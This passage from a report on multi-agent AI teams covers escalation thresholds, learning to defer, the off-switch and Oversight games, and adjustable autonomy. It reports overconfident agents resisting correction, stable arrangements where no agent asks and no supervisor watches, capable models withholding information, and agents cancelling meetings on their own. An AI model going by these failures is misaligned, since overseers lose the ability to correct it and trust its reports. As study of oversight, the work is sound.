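| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

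Records of the agents' work suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Dividing the work used up budget on messages without giving the team more information.

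All four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent on the software repairs, which are the tasks closest to the maintenance team's work. But Kim and colleagues used only twenty repair tasks per configuration, so the small differences between architectures are uncertain.

Central checking appeared to limit the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues report "trace-level error amplification" of 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured more directly by failed tasks, teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Centralised teams had an average success rate of 46.3%, much better than the 37.0% of independent teams but no better than the 46.6% of single agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking, because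 the independent teams also lacked a coordinator to divide up their work.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success from the task, the AI model and the architecture. It explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated R² = 0.373). This is a modest fit, and a much simpler model that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full model was more useful for ranking architectures. It picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks.

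The analysis found that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The statistical evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

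### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on the web research benchmark. The best team beat the single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2, 38.9% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. This fits the 45% rule, since no single agent succeeded on more than 45% of the tasks. But the statistical model predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, and they never did. Independent teams, which had done badly on this benchmark before, beat a single agent with both Gemini models. All three models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the threshold needs testing again.

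Other studies from 2026 also give little support for assuming that teams help. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies covering 516 team configurations. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single-agent methods that either had a similar budget or could try a question several times. Many earlier studies had compared a team with one attempt by one agent, so the team got credit for its extra computation. In one set of experiments, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, but a vote over five separate answers reached 74.7%.

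This may be partly because the agents had nothing new to tell each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents start with the same information, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer. Discussion may still help by making the agents reason for longer, but a single agent can also use its budget to do that.

*Compositional RL* (2026) found no significant correlation between large models' individual benchmark scores and how well they worked in combination. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. But *MoCo* (2026) found that combinations of models could solve some problems that no member could solve alone. These findings are compatible, because a team can solve a few new problems while failing on more of the ones its members could already solve.

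Larger teams also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) reports on teams of 1 to 32 agents building eight web applications. Total token use kept rising as teams grew. On most tasks, the average per agent fell until teams reached around eight agents, then rose.

The experiment suggests that beyond about eight agents, each new member of this kind of team adds more to the bill than the current average per agent. It does not show that eight is the best team size. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent has less to do, and the company pays for the total. The experiment also used only one model and did not measure whether larger teams produced better software.

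### What a supervisor can learn from the team's reports

A supervisor who reads the agents' reports also has a partial view, and accurate reports may not be enough to correct it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example with three independent coin flips, where the question is whether the number of heads is odd or even. Knowing only one or two of the flips doesn't help in guessing the answer, which can be determined only from all three.

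Suppose three software maintenance agents each handle one stage of a payment calculation, and each has an independent 50% chance of having reversed the sign of the amount. The final payment is wrong if an odd number of them reversed it. Each agent can report what it did correctly and with complete confidence, yet a supervisor who reads only two of the reports has a 50% chance of being wrong about the payment. A rule that escalates actions only when an agent is unsure would not escalate any of the three agents' actions.

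Agents may also fail to report a useful fact. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where no agent has the fact, where an agent reasons badly, or where a teammate accepts a wrong answer. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some capable models withheld information from teammates even though they gained nothing by it. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Small incentives for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information.

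There is little evidence that a shared record of the agents' work makes up for their partial views. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) describes two agents working on the same itinerary, where one agent's failure appeared only in its private notes. The study tested two ways of making such information available to teammates and detected no benefit from either. Each test had only 8 to 17 informative comparisons, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

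Agreement between agents can be just as misleading. Suppose all eight maintenance agents judge whether a change is safe, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 43 million cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, Liu and colleagues' model implies that a unanimous answer is wrong about 6% of the time. That is lower than one agent's 10% error rate, but much higher than eight matching reports might suggest.

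Under the same assumptions, a unanimous answer from three agents would be wrong 4.8% of the time, slightly less often than one from eight. Eight independent agents would often disagree, so complete agreement is a sign that they are all relying on the same source. The exact pattern depends on assuming that votes are either completely shared or completely independent. Still, a supervisor should not treat each additional matching report as fresh evidence, particularly if the agents use the same model and have read the same files.

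The same applies to numerical estimates, such as how many hours a repair will take. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging eight estimates reduces the expected squared error only about as much as averaging two independent ones. Even an unlimited number of agents would reduce it no more than two and a half independent agents would.

A team can measure this correlation by giving several agents the same past tasks with known outcomes and checking how often they fail together. Using different models might reduce it, but could also bring in weaker agents. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in centralised teams, accuracy averaged 12.6 percentage points lower than in teams that used only the stronger model. In decentralised teams, mixing raised accuracy by 2 points, mostly because of the stronger members.

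Evidence from outside the team is often more useful than another agent's opinion. In the billing example, none of the eight agents has seen both relevant files, so they might all agree that the change is safe. A test that runs the billing code with the changed function for a customer in Tokyo would reveal the wrong date, even though no agent had suspected it.

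## When an agent should act and when it should ask

A maintenance agent that has read as much as its limits allow must either act or escalate to the supervisor. Escalating always takes some of the supervisor's time, whereas acting takes none but leaves damage for someone to repair if the agent is wrong. The better choice depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how much damage a mistake would do and how reliable the supervisor is.

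### The escalation threshold

Suppose first that the supervisor is always right. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, r the loss from a review, and e the loss from an error.

- Acting costs (1 − p) × e on average.
- Escalating costs r.

An agent should escalate if r < (1 − p) × e, which rearranges to p < 1 − r/e. The escalation threshold is therefore 1 − r/e. In the maintenance team, a review takes 4 minutes and a repair 16, so the threshold is 1 − 4/16, or 75%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is correct.

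Under this rule, an average action should not be reviewed. The team's actions are right 90% of the time, so a review takes 4 minutes and saves an average of only 1.6. The agent that has read ten clean files has an 84.2% chance of being right about its change, so it should submit the change without asking. If the function handles payments and a mistake would take 160 minutes to repair, the threshold for submitting rises to 97.5%, so the same agent should ask.

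The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. A team that can't estimate the cost of an error can decide how many reviews it would accept to prevent one. Accepting four reviews sets the threshold at 75%, and accepting forty sets it at 97.5%. The threshold should be lower when a review delays teammates or when the supervisor has more requests than time, because both raise the cost of a review.

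The rule is much older than language models. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the study of this trade-off to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is a fixed amount c for declining and 1 for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

### A supervisor who can be wrong

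Now suppose the result is right with probability h after the supervisor's review. Escalating then has an expected loss of r + (1 − h) × e, because some errors get through. This is less than (1 − p) × e when p < h − r/e, so the agent should escalate in that case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model instead of a person.

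| Chance that the result is right after review | Threshold if a repair takes 16 minutes | Threshold if a repair takes 160 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 65% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 55% | 77.5% |

Higher stakes raise the threshold towards h but never above it. The agent with an 84.2% chance of being right about the payments function should ask a supervisor who would be right 90% of the time, but not one who would be right 80% of the time, however serious the mistake. This assumes that h accounts for what the supervisor learns from the agent's proposal, which matters because a person who reads the agent's reasoning may do better than either would alone.

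If some cases are harder than others, h should be the supervisor's chance of being right about the case at hand, not their average success rate. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when there is no penalty for asking, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right about that case. Suppose the maintenance code is so tangled that the agent is only 60% likely to be right and the supervisor, with four minutes to look, only 70%. The threshold for this action is 45%, so the agent should act. Using the supervisor's average of, say, 95% would raise the threshold to 70%, and the agent would ask even though the expected benefit is too small to justify the interruption.

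The expert may also know things the system can't see. The maintenance supervisor, for example, might know about the program on a customer's private machine. The system then has to predict when knowledge it doesn't have will help.

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it, and extends it to choosing among several experts. Mozannar and Sontag use records of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier together with a "rejector", which assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows the penalty for deferring to combine a penalty for the expert's errors with a fixed penalty for asking, the same two terms as in the threshold above.

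A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate how likely the classifier and the expert each are to be right, and choose whichever is more likely. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and ends up good at neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one.

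### Asking part-way through

An agent can ask for help before it finishes a task. Shaikh considers an agent that can hand over to a stronger model after any of forty steps. Each step gives some evidence about whether the agent will succeed. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its estimated chance of success is below 75%, which is the stronger model's 90% accuracy minus a relative escalation cost of 15%.

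One way to set the earlier thresholds is to compare handing over immediately with finishing the job alone. This gives a threshold of 82.8% at the first step, because the agent still has most of its work to do. The agent's initial chance of success is 60%, below that threshold, so in Shaikh's simulation it handed over in 68% of cases, mostly at the first step. The best rule also counts the value of waiting for more evidence. It kept the threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, and the agent handed over in 40% of cases. Accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 93.4% under the first rule, and the cost of computation and escalation was 14% lower.

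Waiting helped because each step carried a small penalty and was informative. If the penalty for one more step were larger than that for handing over and accepting the stronger model's errors, the agent should hand over at once. The simulation also gave the agent an exact model of its own evidence, which real agents lack. Shaikh's first test with real models, in which a small coding model handed work to a larger one, confirmed two of three predictions but used a constant threshold, so it did not test the best rule. An agent whose steps change the world has a further reason to ask early. When editing a database, for example, it should ask before the first change it can't undo.

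### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of these rules use the agent's true probability of being right, p, but the agent has only an estimate of it. If the estimate is too high by μ, the agent escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, which effectively lowers the threshold by μ. For example, an agent with a 75% threshold that overestimates p by ten percentage points escalates only when p is below 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident and asks too rarely or underconfident and asks too often.

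Overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are higher. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right but believes it has an 80% chance. It acts and loses an average of 4.8 minutes, 0.8 more than a perfect supervisor's review would have taken. If it is changing the payments function, has a 90% chance of being right and believes it is certain, it loses an average of 16 minutes by acting, 12 more than with a review. Shaikh proves a general limit for an agent that chooses between acting and asking using the threshold at which the expected losses are equal. Its average excess loss is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average size of the mistake in its probability estimates. That limit is 1.6 minutes in the first example and 16 minutes in the second.

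Even perfectly calibrated confidence estimates may not help anyone choose what to review, though. An agent could report 90% confidence in every action and be right 90% of the time. Suppose the maintenance team's 80 daily errors consist of 60 among 120 difficult actions and 20 among the other 680. Agents that always report 90% never escalate, and the repairs take 1,280 minutes. Agents that can identify the difficult actions would escalate those 120. If review catches every error among them, it takes 480 minutes and the remaining repairs take 320, for a total of 800. Shaikh therefore recommends judging estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which also rewards an agent for telling easy cases from hard ones.

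A partial view can make an agent overconfident, because the evidence against its plan may be in something it hasn't read. The agent that relied on a misleading text search, for example, puts its chance of being right at 95.2% when the true figure is 84.2%. If a mistake takes 40 minutes to repair, the threshold for acting without asking is 90%, so the agent submits a change it should have escalated.

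A partial view only partly explains the overconfidence. An agent that reasoned correctly from ten randomly chosen files would allow for the thirty it hadn't read and report 84.2%. An agent becomes overconfident when it treats the absence of warnings in the files it has read as evidence about the rest. Reading less can then make it more confident, because it finds fewer warnings.

Shaikh simulated the consequences by making some failed attempts produce the same evidence as successful ones. As these attempts rose from zero to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also escalated fewer cases, 37% instead of 47%, although it needed more help. A stricter threshold is a poor remedy because the agent can't distinguish these failures from successes and would have to escalate both.

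### The thresholds of eight language models

Language models don't come with a known threshold, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models appeared to use. In each trial, a model made a yes-or-no prediction about a recorded human decision and then chose whether to implement the prediction or escalate. The decisions involved hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments on Wikipedia, film preferences and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Models escalated between 68% and 100% of the moral dilemmas, which were a side check and are not part of the main results.

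The prompt normally included the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, such as the fact that 91% of loan applicants with credit scores above 700 were successful. Every model escalated less as this accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
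|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above half even for predictions certain to be right. Neither size nor family explained the differences. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano.

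These prompts did not mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could greatly change how often its agents ask without meaning to. If an error costs four times as much as a review, two of these models would ask too rarely and six too often. These figures are rough because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. All eight models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

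DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by leaving the accuracy figure out of the prompt. If a model then escalated as often as it had when the stated accuracy was 90%, they took 90% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, since removing the figure might change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

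The models' average estimates of their own accuracy hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Confidence also didn't predict caution. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but had one of the two highest thresholds.

### Teaching a model when to ask

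DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two models towards the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the choice the threshold requires.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
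| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs had almost no effect on Qwen unless it could also reason. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted on too many of them. GPT-5-mini benefited from either change alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked far better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of trials on every dataset, including the film preferences, which were not in the training data.

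However, the prompt gave the model its accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed this figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios. The model followed the same steps but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm when the costs were so lopsided that almost any estimate led to the same choice, but with a cost ratio of four, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. Fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the threshold but not to judge its own accuracy. The maintenance agents would need to get that figure from another source, such as a record of how similar actions turned out.

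### The off-switch game

The threshold assumes that the agent aims to keep the supervisor's costs down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) began a separate line of research on when an agent pursuing a person's interests has a reason to accept that person's control. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

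Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly, because the action then goes ahead only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

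This changes if the person makes mistakes. If the person in the example decides correctly with probability h, waiting is worth 10h − 4, so the agent should wait only if h is above 60%. This is the fallible-supervisor threshold when reviews are free. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

A robot that is certain what a person wants has no reason to wait for that person if they might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the person has limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent harder to correct as well as less likely to ask. But adding artificial doubt isn't a good solution, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it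 is more uncertain than the evidence justifies.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision and assumes the person is always available. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a series of decisions and lets the person choose when to pay attention. At each step, an existing, unmodified agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

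| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action runs | The person can allow, replace or stop the action |

The main results need the interaction to be a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's expected total reward equals the change in Φ. The two players' values can then be written as:

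- Agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy
- Person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

The ask-burden assumption is that the last of these terms doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, meaning that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. This might not hold for a supervisor who needs regular reviews to stay familiar with the code.

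Under these two conditions, if switching from asking to playing in some state doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the person worse off either (Theorem 1). The switch leaves the agent's separate term unchanged, so if the agent is no worse off, Φ has not fallen. By the ask-burden assumption, the person's separate term has not fallen either, so the person's total has not fallen.

The theorem is useful only when its conditions are realistic. If a company rewards its agent for closing tickets while the supervisor deals with the mistakes, there is no reason to expect a shared Φ. The easiest way to guarantee one is to give both players the same reward, but this makes the theorem trivial, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other. The hard part is then writing a reward that reflects what the person cares about. Overman and Bayati's reward penalizes each unsafe action and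 subtracts a small amount for asking and overseeing, so someone has to specify which actions are unsafe.

Theorem 2 applies to this shared reward and assumes that some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions. Among these safe pairs, at least one has the lowest expected oversight cost, and neither player can reduce that cost by changing only its own policy without making the pair unsafe.

This does not guarantee that the players will find a safe pair. Suppose the agent always plays and the person always trusts. According to the outcome table, if only the agent switches to asking, it loses reward without changing the outcome, because the person still trusts. The same happens if only the person switches to overseeing, because the agent still plays. Neither gains by switching alone, so this unsafe pair is stable too, however large the penalty for harm. Overman and Bayati prove that, under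 an extra condition, a large enough penalty makes the best joint policy safe, but players who learn separately may settle on a worse one.

### The gridworld and tool-use experiments

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a gridworld, a simple map on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained an agent to follow an efficient route and then put lava in three places along it. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero. Both players intervened at about half the steps at first and at 28.2% by the end, so avoiding three hazards still took a lot of attention.

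In a variation, the agent received a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the person a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. The agent learned to ask at about 40% of steps and the person to oversee at 32%, again without violations. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. If private rewards differ from a shared one by at most κ, the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to playing, where γ is the weight on later rewards. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava.

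The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 pm but doesn't say when it should end. The experiment trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the person, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

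| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These averages come from ten training runs and show that two separately trained models can learn to coordinate. They provide little evidence about human supervisors, because a language model played the person. The setup also did not include fatigue, and oversight of a risky step always prevented the violation.

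The task was easier than a maintenance agent's in another way. At the risky step in the smart-lock scenario, the prompt included a warning that the user had given no end time. The models had to recognise that the warning mattered, whereas an agent with a compute-limited view may never reach the file that contains the warning. Both models also began by asking and overseeing at about 85% of risky steps, so they had many chances to learn that doing both avoids harm. Players that began by almost always playing and trusting would have had few such chances.

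### A person who cannot override

In the Oversight Game, the person can block only the actions that the agent chooses to submit. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to study what makes an agent ask voluntarily. If the agent doesn't recognise a danger and acts without asking, the person can't stop it, however vigilant they are.

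The maintenance supervisor doesn't have to accept this restriction. If overseeing also worked on actions the agent takes without asking, the supervisor could prevent harm without waiting to be asked. The arrangement in which nobody asks and nobody watches would then no longer be stable wherever the expected harm outweighed the effort of watching. For this to work, the action must take effect after a delay, or the supervisor must be able to reverse it.

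### When each side knows something the other does not

The Oversight Game also assumes that both players see the full state, so they would disagree only about costs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that private information can justify acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and asking is free. In its example, an agent has code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

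| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code's average payoff for them is −1, and a person with version 2.0 should approve. The average payoff across both cases is 1. The agent can raise this to 7/4 by running old code immediately, which risks little, and asking only about new code, which could crash the computer. If the agent could also report which code it has, which a bare request for approval leaves out, the person could make every decision correctly and the average payoff would be 2.

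Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, giving the agent less, or letting the two exchange a limited message can make it optimal for the agent to defer less often rather than more. Yet the team's payoff never falls when its members get more information or can communicate more, so how often an agent defers is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026) adds private information to the Oversight Game. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf quickly. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. The robot doesn't know how much she values speed and safety. She values the retrieval at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound.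 Her expected value is +49, so she trusts the robot.

If the operator infers nothing from the robot's request, she will trust the robot whether or not it asks. Asking then carries a penalty of 100 and changes nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. This happens even though the robot knows about the danger, the operator could stop the retrieval, and both want the same outcome. But if they have agreed that the robot asks only when it finds a hazard, she can infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the retrieval.

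Under this agreement, the robot should ask about a hazard whenever there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would want to stop it. The operator's initial estimate of the danger no longer matters. Without the agreement, she oversees only if that estimate is above 34%, so she doesn't stop any hazard she considers less likely than that.

Tong also considers recurring situations, in which the operator can learn from accidents or the robot can keep asking until she takes notice. In the warehouse example, a single hazardous retrieval provides enough evidence to raise her estimate above 34%, whatever the outcome. She therefore learns nothing new from a request that she takes into account only in the next round. Such a request would be more useful if the hazard's effects took many rounds to become visible. Tong leaves open which combination of learning and asking is best.

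A request is weak evidence of danger if the agent also asks about many safe actions. Suppose only 5% of shelves are unsafe and the robot always asks about those. With the same payoffs, the operator will stop the retrieval in response to a request only if the robot asks about fewer than roughly 10% of the safe shelves. Above that rate, a hazard is so unlikely that she does better to let the retrieval go ahead. The robot could avoid this limit by sending the sensor reading that shows the broken bracket, provided she can understand it.

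## Passing decisions to a person without stopping the team

When one agent escalates a decision to the supervisor, several others may have to stop until they get the answer. An agent will escalate too often if its escalation threshold doesn't account for the time the others spend waiting.

Suppose a maintenance agent has to choose a format for a shared file, and two teammates can't continue until it does. The agent would choose correctly 50% of the time, and the supervisor 98%. A mistake takes 16 minutes to repair, and a review takes 4 minutes.

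- Acting alone costs 50% × 16 = 8 minutes on average.
- Asking costs 4 + 2% × 16 = 4.32 minutes, plus 2 minutes for every minute that the teammates stand idle.

Asking the supervisor would save 3.68 minutes if nobody were waiting. With two idle teammates, it saves time overall only if the added wait is below 1.84 minutes. The review alone takes longer than that, so if the teammates have nothing else to do, the agent should guess, even when the supervisor can start at once. The escalation threshold is 73% when nobody waits and falls by 12.5 percentage points for each minute the two teammates are idle.

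### The early failures of the Electric Elves

Adjustable autonomy means that agents change their own autonomy while running, usually by handing decisions to people or taking them back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published 2002) describes how the waiting problem arose in the Electric Elves, a system that assisted the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Its hardest task was deciding whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but if Friday asked and got no reply, the other attendees were left waiting in the meeting room.

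The first version learned from examples when to ask and what to do otherwise. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but when the agents ran around the clock they made some spectacular mistakes:

- One cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its examples.
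- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit had forced it to decide.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Waiting indefinitely had wasted the team's time, and the time limit returned decisions to an agent that knew no more than before. The repeated postponements came instead from a rule that Friday had learned correctly but that left out the nuisance to everyone else and the number of earlier postponements.

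### Strategies instead of single handovers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the one-time choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions. Each action either gives a person or an agent control of the decision, sometimes for a limited time, or changes the team's coordination constraints. These constraints link one member's work to another's, such as a requirement that everyone arrive at a meeting together. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

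In this notation, H means giving control to the human, A means the agent decides, and D means a change in coordination. The time-limited version of Friday always followed H(5)A, in which the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes, and then decides. Under HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting to give the user more time if no answer comes, and decides only if there is still no answer.

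The value of a strategy depends on four things:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EQ(t) | Expected quality of the decision if whoever has control makes it at time t |
| P(t) | Probability density of a response at time t |
| W(t) | Cost to the team of having no decision until time t |
| D | A change in coordination, which has its own cost but slows the growth of W |

A decision at time t is worth its quality minus the cost of waiting for it. Averaging over the possible response times gives the strategy's expected utility:

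EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, over all times from 0 onwards

For a strategy of asking and then deciding at time T, the integral splits into two parts:

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers an answer that arrives in time, and the second covers the agent taking the decision back. If the team postpones a meeting by 15 minutes when it is due to start, waiting another minute does only as much harm as waiting a minute did 15 minutes earlier. The postponement is worthwhile if, on average, this reduction in harm outweighs the inconvenience it causes.

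Response times matter because they varied widely. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation. Postponing a meeting is most useful when the chance of a prompt answer is moderate, because it saves little waiting if the user will answer soon anyway and achieves nothing if the user is unlikely to answer at all.

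Scerri and colleagues also prove that an agent should eventually take control back if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. But if each extra minute does the same harm and the person is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, the case for waiting never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Taking control back makes sense when delay becomes more harmful or silence suggests that the person is away.

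### Reordering the maintenance team's work

In the file-format example, suppose each of the two teammates has ten minutes of other necessary work and takes half a minute to switch to it. Reordering the work takes one minute in total and removes the first ten minutes of idle time. Before any further idle time, asking still saves 2.68 minutes compared with guessing, so it is the better choice if the answer arrives within 11.34 minutes.

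Now suppose the agent doesn't know when the answer will come. There is a 70% chance that the supervisor is at their desk and will answer in eight minutes, including the review, and a 30% chance that they are in a meeting and will answer in an hour. If the agent takes the decision back, it withdraws the request and the supervisor doesn't review it.

| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 8.0 minutes |
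| Ask and wait, with teammates idle | 51.5 minutes |
| Ask, then act after ten minutes, with teammates idle | 22.6 minutes |
| Reorder the work, ask and wait | 35.3 minutes |
| Reorder the work, ask, then act after ten minutes | 6.4 minutes |

The team needs both reordering and a time limit. Without a time limit, a 30% chance of a long absence by the supervisor outweighs the team's entire gain from a better decision. Reordering is needed because the teammates otherwise lose a combined 16 minutes, even when the supervisor answers promptly.

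### Selecting a strategy with a Markov decision process

The best strategy changes as a user moves around or a meeting gets closer. Scerri and colleagues therefore had each Friday agent choose its actions with a Markov decision process (MDP), which is simpler than a POMDP because the agent can see the current state. The state records who has control, whether anyone has answered and what time it is. For meetings, it also includes the user's location and any postponements so far, giving about 2,800 states per meeting.

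| Action | What can happen | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask someone | That person gains control and may answer in the next interval | Minus the costs of waiting and of contacting them |
| Wait | Control stays where it is, and an answer may arrive | Minus the cost of waiting |
| Change coordination | The clock moves back by the time gained | Minus the cost of the change |

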